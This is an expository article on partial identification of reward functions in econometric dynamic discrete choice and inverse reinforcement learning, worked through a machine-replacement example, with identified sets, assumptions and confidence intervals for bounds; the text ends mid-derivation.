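# Partial identification of rewards: identified sets and confidence regions in econometrics and inverse reinforcement learning

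## What can observed choices reveal about a reward function?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from the behaviour of an agent that presumably pursues it. A reward function gives the immediate benefit of each action in each situation, which econometricians call payoff or flow utility. Econometricians were studying nearly the same problem before computer scientists named it IRL. In their version, called dynamic discrete choice, a forward-looking agent chooses repeatedly from a finite menu and receives private random shocks to the utility of each option. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) lists typical uses in both fields. A labour economist watches workers choose between job offers, a health economist wants to know how physicians trade off risk and benefit in treatment decisions, and a robotics engineer wants a reward function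 that makes a machine fly a helicopter the way expert pilots do. The analyst has a log of situations and actions but no record of rewards.

Usually many reward functions fit such a log equally well. In econometrics, the identified set is the set of all parameter values consistent with the distribution of the data and the maintained assumptions, and partial identification is the study of such sets. *Partial Identification in Econometrics* (Tamer, 2010) traces the idea to Ragnar Frisch, who in 1934 wanted to find the slope of the line relating two variables when his measurements of them, x₁ and x₂, both contained error. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values, and the covariance is positive, the slope must lie between cov(x₁, x₂)/var(x₂) and var(x₁)/cov(x₁, x₂). The observed correlations give no reason to prefer one point in that interval to another. Frisch's set is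 sharp, meaning that it contains only values consistent with the data and assumptions. An outer set contains the sharp set and possibly other values.

Observed behaviour is enough to imitate an agent, but predicting how the agent will behave in a new environment requires the reward, because decision rules change with the environment. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives this reason for recovering the reward, with reference to the economist Robert Lucas.

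### States, actions and values

Both fields describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process with finitely many states s and actions a. Taking action a in state s yields the reward r(s,a) and moves the agent to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), which depends only on the current state and action. The agent discounts future rewards by a factor β per period, where β is between 0 and 1 (IRL papers mostly write γ).

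A policy gives the probability p(a|s) of each action in each state; econometricians say choice probabilities. The value V(s) of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onwards. If the agent takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards, the expected sum is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[V(s′)|s,a],

and the difference A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) is the advantage of the action.

In the inverse problem, the analyst knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the choice probabilities, and looks for r. Assuming the probabilities are known exactly is an idealisation, but it is harmless at this stage. Cao and colleagues point out that observed frequencies converge to the true p(a|s) and P(s′|s,a) if the agent visits every state and tries every action infinitely often. The analyst still needs a model of behaviour that links rewards to choices.

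### Exact optimality

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the agent's policy is optimal, and characterised all the reward functions for which that is true. The characterisation takes a few lines. Suppose some action has a positive advantage in some state. Then the agent could do better by taking it there, and the policy is not optimal. Suppose instead that no action has a positive advantage. V(s) is the average of Q(s,a) over the actions the agent takes, and an average that no term exceeds equals the largest term. So V(s) = max Q(s,a) in every state, which is Bellman's condition for an optimal policy. A reward function therefore fits if and only if

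A(s,a) ≤ 0 for every state and action,

with A computed from that reward and the observed policy.

By the same averaging argument, every action the agent takes has an advantage of exactly zero. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this result for problems with a finite horizon and adds that if all the untaken actions have strictly negative advantages, the observed policy is the only optimal one. In Ng and Russell's setting, rewards depend only on the state, so the current reward is the same whatever the agent does and drops out of the comparison. The observed action must then lead to next states with at least as high an expected value as any other action would, as Oh derives in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

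Machine-learning theorists call the set of all rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal the feasible reward set. This set is the identified set of IRL under exact optimality. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) defines it by the advantage inequality above, and *Reward Compatibility* (2025) credits the definition to two papers by Metelli and colleagues from 2021 and 2023. The 2021 paper also gave an explicit formula for the rewards in the set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) still uses the term, but first rescales rewards so that they are non-negative and sum to one.

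Without such a rescaling, the identified set is very large. Advantages are linear in the reward, so if r fits the observed policy, so does any positive multiple of r. A reward that is zero everywhere fits every policy because it makes all actions equally good. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and responded with a heuristic, choosing the reward that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives. This gives one usable answer, but the analyst is choosing among rewards that all fit the observed behaviour.

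### Random shocks and the softmax rule

Exact optimality is an awkward assumption for an agent who takes different actions in the same state. It implies that she is exactly indifferent between those actions, so the same reward functions fit her behavior whether she takes one of them half the time or one time in a hundred.

In the econometric account, which goes back to John Rust's work of 1987 and 1994 and his application to bus engine replacement, choices vary because of factors the analyst cannot see. Each period the agent observes a shock ε(a) for every action and chooses the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a), so her choice looks random to the analyst even though it is deterministic given the shocks. The shocks are independent across periods, given the state and action, and the agent knows the true transition probabilities.

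In applied work the shocks usually follow a Gumbel distribution, also known as type 1 extreme value, whose distribution function is exp(−exp(−(x − δ))) at unit scale. Its convenience lies in how it behaves under maximisation. The largest of several independent Gumbel variables with locations ν₁, …, ν_k is again Gumbel, with location ln Σ exp(νᵢ), and the i-th variable is the largest with probability exp(νᵢ)/Σ exp(νⱼ). Apply this to Q(s,a) + ε(a), choose δ so that the shocks have mean zero, and let V(s) now stand for the expected value of being in s before the shocks arrive. The result is

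p(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)) and V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s,a′)),

where both sums run over the available actions. The choice rule has the name softmax in machine learning and logit in economics.

Maximum-entropy IRL gives the same pair of equations without shocks. Its agent randomises because she receives a bonus equal to the entropy of her policy. In each state she picks probabilities q(a) to maximise Σ q(a)Q(s,a) − Σ q(a) ln q(a), where the second term, with its minus sign, is the entropy bonus. The first-order condition is Q(s,a) − ln q(a) − 1 − η = 0, where η is the multiplier that keeps the probabilities summing to one. Hence q(a) is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)), and substituting back gives a maximum of ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)).

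Kang proves that a model with unit-scale, mean-zero Gumbel shocks and a model with an entropy bonus of weight one produce the same Q, the same policy and the same distribution of observed histories when they share a reward and discount factor. Even unlimited data on states and actions therefore cannot distinguish an agent with private shocks from one with a taste for randomness. The algebra above depends on the Gumbel shape, but the mean of the shocks matters little, because changing it shifts every Q by the same constant and leaves choices unchanged.

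### Every reward that fits under Gumbel shocks

The softmax rule is easy to invert. Taking logs gives ln p(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), and writing out Q gives

r(s,a) = ln p(a|s) + V(s) − β E[V(s′)|s,a].

Any reward that fits must have this form for some V. Conversely, every function V on the states gives a reward that fits. If r is defined by the formula for an arbitrary V, then r(s,a) + β E[V(s′)|s,a] equals ln p(a|s) + V(s). Its log-sum-exp over actions is V(s) + ln Σ p(a|s), which is V(s) because the probabilities sum to one. So V solves the agent's dynamic programming equation. Because β is below one, the solution is unique, so V is the agent's value function under r and p(a|s) is her policy. The rewards given by the formula, as V varies, therefore make up the sharp identified set.

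Cao and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 1 for any positive weight λ on entropy, with λ multiplying the log probability. They also note that with n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries, but the choice probabilities supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers because they sum to one in each state. That leaves n free numbers, one V(s) per state.

Econometricians had the main point two decades earlier. Rust showed in 1994 that dynamic discrete choice models are generically not identified, and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out the degree of underidentification for shocks with any known continuous distribution. They used Hotz and Miller's 1993 result that, given the shock distribution, choice probabilities determine the differences between the values of actions. Once the discount factor, the shock distribution, and the current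 utility and future value of one reference action are fixed, exactly one set of utilities for the remaining actions fits the data, but fixing them differently gives another set that fits equally well. The proof covers two periods, with a remark that it extends to any finite number, so the infinite-horizon formula is due to Cao and colleagues. Magnac and Thesmar's result is broader in another respect, because it also shows that choices do not identify the discount factor or the shock distribution, both of which the formula above takes as given.

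Two rewards produce the same softmax policy if and only if their difference has the form Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)|s,a] for some function Φ of the state. IRL researchers call adding such a term potential shaping. Shaping also preserves the optimal policy under exact optimality, but Cao and colleagues note that it does not generate every reward that fits a given policy when the transition probabilities are fixed. The optimality inequality can be slack for actions the agent never takes, which makes the feasible set larger.

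### A machine that wears out

A small example shows what these sets look like. A machine is either new or worn, and each period its owner keeps it or replaces it. If she keeps it, a new machine becomes worn with probability 0.5 and a worn one stays worn. If she replaces it, she starts the next period with a new machine. The discount factor is 0.9, and her shocks are Gumbel. She replaces a new machine with probability 0.1 and a worn one with probability 0.5.

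For keeping a new machine the formula gives

r(new, keep) = ln 0.9 + V(new) − 0.9 [0.5 V(new) + 0.5 V(worn)] = −0.105 + 0.55 V(new) − 0.45 V(worn).

The other three rewards follow in the same way. The last two columns fill in numbers for two choices of V.

| Situation | Reward for any V(new), V(worn) | Reward A: V(new) = 0, V(worn) = 0 | Reward B: V(new) = 10, V(worn) = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a new machine | −0.105 + 0.55 V(new) − 0.45 V(worn) | −0.105 | 1.795 |
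| Replace a new machine | −2.303 + 0.1 V(new) | −2.303 | −1.303 |
| Keep a worn machine | −0.693 + 0.1 V(worn) | −0.693 | 0.107 |
| Replace a worn machine | −0.693 + V(worn) − 0.9 V(new) | −0.693 | −1.693 |

Reward B describes a plausible business. A new machine earns money, a worn one barely breaks even, and replacing a machine costs money. With a worn machine, keeping is worth 0.107 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.307 and replacing is worth −1.693 + 0.9 × 10 = 7.307, so the owner does each half the time. With a new machine, keeping is worth 2.197 (ln 9) more than replacing, so she keeps it nine times out of ten. Reward A gives the same probabilities for a different reason. Its entries are the logs of the choice probabilities, and the future is worth the same whatever she does, so only today's reward affects her choice. With a worn machine, that reward is the same for keeping and replacing. Cao and colleagues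 observe that many maximum-entropy IRL methods tacitly assume a reward of this kind by treating the value function as constant, and so treat the agent as myopic.

The set of rewards that fit is a two-dimensional plane in the four-dimensional space of rewards. One direction in the plane adds the same constant to every reward, which affects no decision. For example, adding 10 to both values raises all four rewards by 1. The direction that matters changes the difference D = V(new) − V(worn). Today's payoff from keeping exceeds today's payoff from replacing by 2.197 + 0.45D when the machine is new and by 0.9D when it is worn. D is 0 under Reward A and 2 under Reward B. A D of −5 fits her choices equally well, though it is hard to believe of a machine, because it would mean that the owner enjoys replacing worn machines but does better with a worn one than with a new one.

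They do rule out a great deal else. Magnac and Thesmar show that, for a given discount factor and shock distribution, the data pin down a particular comparison between two plans. In one plan the agent takes some action now and the reference action next period; in the other she takes the reference action both times; after that she behaves optimally in either case. Let replacement be the reference action. Both plans then leave the owner with a new machine two periods from now, so everything later cancels, and what remains is

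r(new, keep) − r(new, replace) + 0.45 [r(worn, replace) − r(new, replace)] = 2.92

r(worn, keep) − r(worn, replace) + 0.9 [r(worn, replace) − r(new, replace)] = 1.45.

Rewards A and B both satisfy these two equations, as does every other point of the plane. A reward of zero everywhere fails them.

If the same owner is exactly optimal, all four advantages must be zero, because she takes both actions in both states. The rewards that fit are those in the table with the leading constants deleted. The probabilities 0.1 and 0.5 no longer affect the set, which again includes the zero reward. Exact optimality is more informative about an owner who always takes the same action in a given state. Suppose she always keeps a new machine and always replaces a worn one. If keeping the new machine has reward 1.9 and replacing the worn one has reward −1, her values are V(new) = 10 and V(worn) = 8. The rewards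 of the two actions she never takes have only upper limits, r(new, replace) ≤ 1 and r(worn, keep) ≤ 0.8.

### Width and sampling error

So far we have assumed that the probabilities are known. A real log is finite, so they have to be estimated, which adds a second source of uncertainty. Tamer distinguishes identification, which concerns what one could learn from an infinitely large sample, from statistical inference, which concerns what one can conclude from the sample at hand.

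Suppose the log contains 100 periods with a new machine and 100 with a worn one. The observed replacement rate for new machines has a standard error of 0.03, so observing 0.14 when the true rate is 0.10 would not be unusual. With 0.14 in the formula (and 0.5 still correct for worn machines), the right-hand sides of the two equations above become 2.39 and 1.15 instead of 2.92 and 1.45. The choice probabilities enter only through these constants, so the estimated plane is parallel to the true one but shifted. With 10,000 periods in each state, an error of the same number of standard errors would give a rate of 0.104, and the right-hand sides would be 2.86 and 1.41. More data brings the estimated plane closer to the true one but does not narrow the possible values of D.

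If the analyst must also estimate the transition probabilities, estimation error tilts the plane as well as shifting it. Errors in the transition probabilities also change the inequalities implied by exact optimality. Suppose the owner always replaces worn machines, the same two rewards are known, and the analyst estimates the chance of wear as 0.6 when it is actually 0.5. The estimated upper limit on r(worn, keep) is then 0.69 instead of 0.80. More data would correct the limit but would not show how far below it the reward lies.

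If two rewards induce exactly the same expert behaviour, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them, so both remain in the identified set. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes this ambiguity for demonstrations and several other sources of data, and notes that it is harmless when every compatible reward leads to the same result in the intended use.

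A different kind of data can shrink the set. Cao and colleagues prove that observing agents who share a reward but face sufficiently different transition probabilities or discount factors identifies the reward up to an additive constant, provided that a common reward exists. In the machine example, their condition holds if the same owner also runs a second machine with the same rewards but a wear rate other than 0.5. The reward for replacing a new machine involves only V(new), and the reward for keeping a worn one involves only V(worn), so the values on the second machine differ from those on the first by known constants. The reward for keeping a new machine then gives an equation in D that has one solution and that more data from the original machine could not provide.

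The two literatures have mostly handled sampling error differently. According to *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, IRL theorists study how close the feasible set computed from an estimated policy is to the true one. Econometricians have built confidence regions, some for the true parameter and some for the whole identified set.

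## How do assumptions about the decision-maker widen or narrow the set of rewards?

The plane of rewards that fits the machine owner's choices depends on assuming that her shocks are Gumbel, her discount factor is 0.9, and she plans correctly. An analyst who also assumes that replacement costs the same whatever the old machine's condition gets a smaller set, while one who doubts the discount factor gets a larger one. Since 1989, the econometrician Charles Manski and others have developed a research programme to show how the set depends on the assumptions. In the procedure Molinari (2020) describes in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, the researcher first works out what can be learned from the data with almost no assumptions, then adds assumptions step by step and reports how each step changes the set. The set may shrink to a single point, but that is not the aim.

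With rewards, the analyst has to start with a model of behaviour. Here we use the softmax model from the previous section and again assume that the choice probabilities are known exactly.

### Narrowing the plane

The two equations that the owner's choices pin down can be rearranged to give the rewards for keeping in terms of the rewards for replacing:

r(new, keep) = 2.921 + 1.45 r(new, replace) − 0.45 r(worn, replace)

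r(worn, keep) = 1.448 + 0.9 r(new, replace) + 0.1 r(worn, replace).

The rewards for replacing can be any two numbers, so the reward for keeping a new machine can be anything too.

Suppose the analyst assumes that the reward for keeping a machine is never negative and the reward for replacing one is never positive. Then r(new, keep) is largest when r(new, replace) is 0 and r(worn, replace) is −14.485, the value at which r(worn, keep) reaches zero. This gives 2.921 + 0.45 × 14.485 = 9.440. It is smallest when r(worn, replace) is 0 and r(new, replace) is at its lowest allowed value, −1.448/0.9 = −1.609, which gives 2.921 − 1.45 × 1.609 = 0.588. The sign assumptions alone therefore restrict r(new, keep) to [0.588, 9.440].

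If we drop the sign restrictions and assume instead that replacement has the same reward c in both states, the equations become r(new, keep) = 2.921 + c and r(worn, keep) = 1.448 + c. The first reward exceeds the second by 1.473 for any c, but the level of both is still undetermined. Adding the sign restrictions back bounds both levels. The reward for replacement is at most zero, so c ≤ 0, and the reward for keeping a worn machine is at least zero, so c ≥ −1.448. The reward for keeping a new machine therefore lies between 2.921 − 1.448 = 1.473 and 2.921.

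| Assumptions added to the softmax model | Reward for keeping a new machine | Excess over keeping a worn one |
|---|---|---|
| None | any number | any number |
| Keeping pays at least 0, replacing at most 0 | 0.588 to 9.440 | 0.588 to 9.440 |
| Replacing pays the same in both states | any number | 1.473 |
| Both of these | 1.473 to 2.921 | 1.473 |
| Replacing pays 0 in both states | 2.921 | 1.473 |

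An analyst who only wants to compare new and worn machines needs only the assumption of equal replacement payoffs, so that assumption deserves the most scrutiny. It could easily be wrong, since a worn machine may have a lower trade-in value. In general, the excess is 1.473 + 0.55 [r(new, replace) − r(worn, replace)]. If replacing a worn machine may cost up to 0.5 more than replacing a new one, the excess lies between 1.473 and 1.748. For example, Reward B in the earlier table satisfies the sign assumptions and has replacement costs that differ by 0.39, so its excess is 1.688.

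### Sharp sets and outer sets

Under both kinds of assumption, the sharp set of rewards (those that fit and no others) is the line segment traced out as c runs from −1.448 to 0. Along this segment, r(new, keep) ranges over [1.473, 2.921], r(worn, keep) over [0, 1.448] and the replacement payoff over [−1.448, 0]. Each interval is sharp for its own reward, but reporting only the three intervals amounts to reporting a box, which is an outer set. The box includes the combination r(new, keep) = 1.473 and r(worn, keep) = 1.448, where the first exceeds the second by 0.024, although the excess is 1.473 for every reward that fits.

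Outer sets are often much easier to work out, and Molinari notes that they may be enough for a particular question, such as whether a policy has a non-negative effect. The box is enough to show that a new machine earns more than a worn one, but not to test the claim that the difference is 1. According to Molinari, the general drawback of outer sets is that they give weaker predictions and make wrong assumptions harder to detect.

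### Why a payoff of zero is an assumption

Most applied work starts from the last row of the table and sets the payoff of one action to zero in every state. Economists call this a normalisation, although it is more than a choice of units. Fixing the scale of the shocks at one only sets the unit in which the analyst measures rewards, and adding the same constant to every reward changes no decision. Setting one action's payoff to zero in all n states fixes all n free numbers V(s), only one of which can be fixed harmlessly. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, call the practice "not innocuous" because it can affect other estimates and predictions about new policies. In models of firms entering and leaving a market, for example, it often means assuming that a closing firm's assets have no scrap value.

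In the machine example, conclusions can depend heavily on which action is assigned a reward of zero. If replacing has a reward of zero, keeping has a reward of 2.921 when the machine is new and 1.448 when it is worn, and the owner is better off by 1.609 with a new machine. If keeping has a reward of zero instead, the two equations give −1.716 for replacing a new machine and +0.962 for replacing a worn one, and the owner is better off by 1.069 with a worn machine. Both sets of rewards fit her choices perfectly. But a slightly higher rate of wear would lower her expected value under the first and raise it under the second, so an analyst who treated the choice of zero as a matter of units could get the direction of the effect wrong.

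A second machine with the same rewards but a different wear rate, as described earlier, can help narrow the set of rewards without fixing any payoff, but it may provide very little information. The second wear rate enters the equation for V(new) − V(worn) through its distance from 0.5. If that rate is 0.51 instead of 0.6, a given error in the equation's constants produces roughly ten times as much error in V(new) − V(worn). Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, prove a similar result for firms that compete with rivals. Rivals' entry probabilities of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 can be enough to identify a payoff exactly in theory. But if each rival affects the payoff separately, a tenfold reduction in the variation requires about a hundred times as much data. In their data on airline entry, the interval for the best-measured effect of a rival is 52.7 units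 wide, while the observed behaviour spans 8.9.

### An unknown discount factor

Magnac and Thesmar showed that choices do not identify the discount factor, but applied economists still need a value for it. According to Hao and colleagues, most studies fix it between 0.9 and 0.99, while studies that estimate it often find lower values.

Suppose replacement has the same payoff in both states but β is unknown. Since replacement also leads to a new machine from either state, V(new) − V(worn) is 1.609 for every β. By the earlier algebra, the reward for keeping exceeds the reward for replacing by 2.197 + 0.805β when the machine is new and by 1.609β when it is worn. The reward for keeping a new machine therefore exceeds the reward for keeping a worn one by 2.197 − 0.805β. This difference was 1.473 at β = 0.9, but it can now range from 2.197, for an owner who ignores the future, down to just above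 1.393. With the sign assumptions added, every β from 0 up to 1 still fits, and the interval for the reward of keeping a new machine widens from [1.473, 2.921] to roughly [1.393, 3.002].

Further assumptions about the rewards can narrow the set of possible values of β. If replacing the machine earns nothing and a worn machine earns at most half as much as a new one, then 1.609β ≤ (2.197 + 0.805β)/2, so β is at most 0.910. If a worn machine earns exactly half as much, β is 0.910. Hao and colleagues prove a general result for linear restrictions on rewards in a model with J states. With more than J suitable equalities, β must be a root of certain polynomials, which leaves at most J − 1 values except in degenerate cases. With J equalities and some inequalities, the set for β is a union of intervals. Many such restrictions come from economic theory, such as that a payoff rises with a market price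 or that a cost doubles when all input prices double. Hao and colleagues also give conditions under which β is identified even though the rewards are not.

Hao and colleagues apply their method to fields in Story County, Iowa, where owners choose each year between corn and soybeans. Soybeans enrich the soil, so planting corn after corn brings in money now but reduces later harvests. Hao and colleagues sort the fields into three types. A third of the fields are "partial rotators", where corn follows corn about 40 per cent of the time. For these fields, they set the soybean payoff to zero and assume that the payoff of corn after corn never falls when the market for corn improves. The discount factor then lies in [0.681, 0.848].

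The two ends of this interval come from small changes in behaviour. Between poor and middling markets, the probability of planting corn after corn rises from 0.385 to 0.431 while the future loss from doing so shrinks. An owner patient enough to have a β above 0.848 would have responded more strongly to the smaller loss, so the current payoff would have to fall, which the assumption forbids. Between middling and good markets, the probability drops to 0.416 while the future loss grows. An owner with a β below 0.681 would give the growing loss too little weight to explain the drop, so the current payoff would again have to fall.

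Hao and colleagues report the interval without a confidence set, and say that a confidence set would be wider. Their checks suggest that the difference could be large. The data cover 583,390 pixels of farmland, but they estimate the probabilities of moving between good and bad markets from only 16 year-to-year transitions, which they smooth. Without the smoothing, the interval is [0.459, 0.629], which does not overlap with the original. Two other ways of sorting the fields into types give [0, 0.954] and [0, 0.771]. For the fields that nearly always rotate, no discount factor satisfies the assumption, so Hao and colleagues conclude that it fails for that type.

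### Unknown shocks

The machine example shows how much depends on the convenient choice of Gumbel shocks. Here β is still 0.9 and the replacement payoffs are still equal, but the shocks can have any continuous distribution that is the same in both states. Δ is the amount by which the value of keeping over replacing is larger for a new machine than for a worn one. Replacing is worth the same from either state, so V(new) exceeds V(worn) only because keeping is worth more. Each small rise in the value of keeping raises the owner's expected value by that rise times the probability that she keeps. This probability rises from 0.5 for a worn machine to 0.9 for a new one, so V(new) − V(worn) lies between 0.5Δ and 0.9Δ. The excess reward for keeping a new machine is Δ − 0.45 [V(new) − V(worn)], so it lies between 0.595Δ and 0.775Δ.

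So a new machine earns more than a worn one whatever the shape of the shock distribution. The size of the difference depends on Δ, the distance between two percentiles of that distribution, and Δ cannot be identified from choices alone. Under Gumbel shocks, Δ is 2.197 and the difference is 1.473, compared with 2.324 and 1.565 under normal shocks of the same variance.

In larger problems an analyst cannot do this by hand. Christensen and Connault (2019), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, start from the assumed distribution and consider all distributions within a chosen statistical distance of it. For each candidate set of payoffs and values, they look for the distributions in this neighbourhood that reproduce the observed choice probabilities, satisfy the agent's dynamic programming equation and make some prediction as small or as large as possible. They show that this search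 over infinitely many distributions reduces to a convex optimisation problem with a small, fixed number of variables. They then search over the payoffs and values as well. As the neighbourhood grows, the bounds approach the sharp bounds for a completely unknown distribution, provided that the starting distribution has wide enough support. Their method begins with a full model and loosens it, which is the reverse of Manski's programme.

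They target a prediction rather than the set of rewards, as did Norets and Tang (2014) before them. Christensen and Connault report that Norets and Tang constructed identified sets of predictions in dynamic models with two actions, without assuming the shape of the shocks' distribution, and used Bayesian methods for inference.

### Experts who make mistakes

IRL theorists mostly work without shocks, so for them the assumption in doubt is that the expert is optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* replaces that assumption with a given bound ε_k for each demonstrator k. A reward fits demonstrator k if, under that reward, she earns at most ε_k less than the best possible policy would. The paper measures earnings as average discounted reward and scales rewards to be non-negative and sum to one. A larger ε_k gives a larger set. The analyst keeps only the rewards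 that fit every demonstrator, so adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* also gives a condition under which the set must shrink. Suppose one owner starts with a new machine, keeps it while it is new and replaces it once it is worn. She uses two of the four combinations of state and action. A reward of one half on each of these two and zero on the others makes her optimal, so it is in her set. A second owner never replaces anything. She spends a discounted share of 0.818 of her time keeping a worn machine, which earns nothing under this reward, so she earns 0.409 less than the first owner. If her declared bound is below 0.409, this reward drops out of the set. In general, the set must shrink if the new owner's bound is smaller than the share of time she spends on combinations not seen before, divided by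 the number of combinations already seen.

When some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal and their bounds are small, the policy that is optimal under the true reward is nearly optimal under every remaining reward. Another theorem gives a similar result without a near-optimal demonstrator, provided the demonstrators are varied enough and their bounds are nearly tight. These results assume that the declared bounds are correct. A bound that is too generous gives an outer set, which is wider than necessary but still contains the true reward, whereas one that is too strict can exclude the true reward, and adding demonstrators cannot restore it. The paper takes the bounds as given, but in practice it may be hard to say how far from optimal a person is before knowing what she wants.

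### A wrong model of behaviour

Even if an analyst's model of the decision-maker is wrong, the conclusions she draws from it may still be correct. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask when this is guaranteed. In their setup, a person behaves according to one rule, and the analyst infers the person's reward by assuming another. The analyst's model is robust to this error if, whatever the true reward is, every reward she might infer is equivalent to it. Two rewards are equivalent under the weaker of their two standards if they have the same optimal policies, and under the stricter one if they give the same ranking of all policies.

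Exact optimality tolerates no error under either standard. Under the stricter standard, the maximum-entropy model tolerates only a wrong weight on entropy, because that error just multiplies the inferred reward by a positive number. The third model, Boltzmann rationality, applies the softmax rule to the values an agent would have if she behaved optimally from the next period on. Under the stricter standard it tolerates only a wrong degree of randomness. Under the weaker standard it tolerates any behaviour in which every action has some chance and the best actions are the most likely. That still excludes people who follow the maximum-entropy rule, because they may take a worse action more often than a better one.

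None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, however small the error and even under the weaker standard. The result for the discount factor requires that the agent's actions have some effect on the next state. Potential shaping helps explain why the models are not robust. Adding Φ(s) − βE[Φ(s′)|s,a] to the reward does not change the behavior of an agent with discount factor β. For an analyst who uses β′, the added term equals a harmless shaping term plus (β′ − β)E[Φ(s′)|s,a]. Since Φ can be arbitrarily large, this remainder can outweigh the true reward even when β′ and β are almost equal.

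The argument holds only if the reward function can take any form. Skalse and Abate allow this, and even let rewards depend on the next state. In the machine example, assuming equal replacement payoffs removes most of that freedom, because it fixes V(new) − V(worn) at 1.609 for every discount factor. An analyst who used a discount factor of 0.95 when the owner's was 0.9 would then estimate the excess reward for keeping a new machine at 1.433 instead of 1.473.

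## What should a confidence region for a partially identified reward cover?

We again assume that the reward for replacing a machine is the same in both states and at most zero, and that the reward for keeping one is at least zero. The owner's reward for keeping a new machine then lies between 1.473 and 2.921. With a finite log, the analyst can only estimate these two bounds, so the estimated interval must be widened to allow for sampling error. How much to widen it depends on what the widened interval should contain.

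### The whole set or each value in it

A region has set coverage of 95% if it contains the entire identified set with probability 0.95. It has point coverage of 95% if, for each value in the set, it contains that value with probability at least 0.95. Early confidence intervals for bounds, such as those of Horowitz and Manski around 2000, were designed to cover the whole set. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, proposed covering the true value instead. Any region that contains the whole set also contains each value in it, so set coverage implies point coverage. The converse does not hold, so a region designed for point coverage can be smaller.

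Point coverage is the natural requirement if the owner has one actual reward for keeping a new machine and the analyst wants to know it. But if the analyst claims that the region contains every reward that fits the owner's behaviour, the claim is true only if the region contains the whole identified set, including both ends. A manufacturer designing a maintenance contract that must work tolerably for every reward that fits would need this stronger claim. As Molinari reports, Henry and Onatski argued in 2012 that a policymaker who wants robust decisions may prefer set coverage for this reason.

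Sometimes a confidence region has no single true value to cover. Molinari mentions surveys in which many people give a range for the probability of a future event when the survey lets them. The true average of such beliefs is itself an interval, so only set coverage makes sense. An owner with no settled view of what a working machine is worth to her would be a similar case.

### Five hundred decisions in each state

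Let p be the owner's probability of replacing a new machine and q her probability of replacing a worn one. With equal replacement payoffs, V(new) − V(worn) is ln(q/p), and the two ends of the interval are

U = ln((1 − p)/p) + 0.45 ln(q/p)

L = ln((1 − p)/p) − ln((1 − q)/q) − 0.45 ln(q/p).

Suppose the log holds 500 decisions in each state, the analyst knows the transition probabilities, and the observed replacement rates are exactly 0.1 and 0.5. Then the estimates of L and U are 1.473 and 2.921. The standard errors of the two rates are √(0.1 × 0.9/500) = 0.0134 and √(0.5 × 0.5/500) = 0.0224.

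The delta method turns these into standard errors for L and U by treating both formulas as linear near the estimates. The slopes are

∂U/∂p = −1/(p(1 − p)) − 0.45/p = −15.61 and ∂U/∂q = 0.45/q = 0.90

∂L/∂p = −1/(p(1 − p)) + 0.45/p = −6.61 and ∂L/∂q = 1/(q(1 − q)) − 0.45/q = 3.10.

The errors in the two rates are independent, so their contributions to the variance add. The standard error of L is √((6.61 × 0.0134)² + (3.10 × 0.0224)²) = 0.113, and the standard error of U is √((15.61 × 0.0134)² + (0.90 × 0.0224)²) = 0.210. U is less certain because it depends heavily on how often she replaces a new machine, which she did only 50 times.

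For set coverage, the analyst moves each estimated end outwards by 1.96 standard errors, which gives [1.25, 3.33]. Each true end falls outside this region with probability 0.025. The two estimation errors have a correlation of 0.84, so a log that gives too high an estimate of L usually does the same for U, and the region almost never misses both ends at once. The probability that it misses at least one end is therefore about 0.025 + 0.025 = 0.05.

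### Why a one-sided critical value is enough

Imbens and Manski observed that when the identified interval is wide, the true value can be close to at most one of its ends. Suppose the true reward is 2.921. The region misses it if the region's upper end is too low. For the region to lie entirely above it, the estimated lower end would have to be about 1.45 too high, which is more than twelve of its standard errors. The analyst can therefore allocate the whole 5% risk of error to the near end. Since she does not know which end that is, she moves each end outwards by 1.645 of its standard errors, the one-sided critical value, which gives [1.29, 3.27].

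Over many logs of this length, the second region contains each end of the set, 1.473 and 2.921, about 95% of the time, and a reward in the middle, such as 2.2, almost always. It contains the whole set only about 90% of the time. The first region contains the whole set 95% of the time and each end 97.5% of the time.

The two regions differ little in length, 2.08 against 1.98, because most of each comes from the identified interval, which is 1.45 wide. With 50,000 decisions in each state, the region for the set would be [1.45, 2.96], and more data could hardly shorten it. Molinari recommends reporting an estimate of the set next to the confidence region so that readers can see how much of the region is due to sampling error. Neither region allows for errors in the assumptions, so the stated 95% no longer applies if replacing a worn machine costs more than replacing a new one.

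### When the interval shrinks to a point

The argument for 1.645 fails when the interval is short compared with its standard errors, because the region can then miss the true value on either side. Imbens and Manski show this for the average of a variable between 0 and 1, such as an employment rate, when some people do not answer a survey. The missing answers could all be 0 or all be 1, so the identified interval is as wide as the share of missing answers. An analyst who knows that share only has to estimate the average among those who answered. Both ends of the interval then have the same error, with standard error s.

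Let w be the width and C the critical value, and suppose the true value is at the lower end. The region misses it if the common error is above Cs, or if it is so far below zero that even the upper limit is too low, which means below −(Cs + w). The probability of covering the true value is therefore

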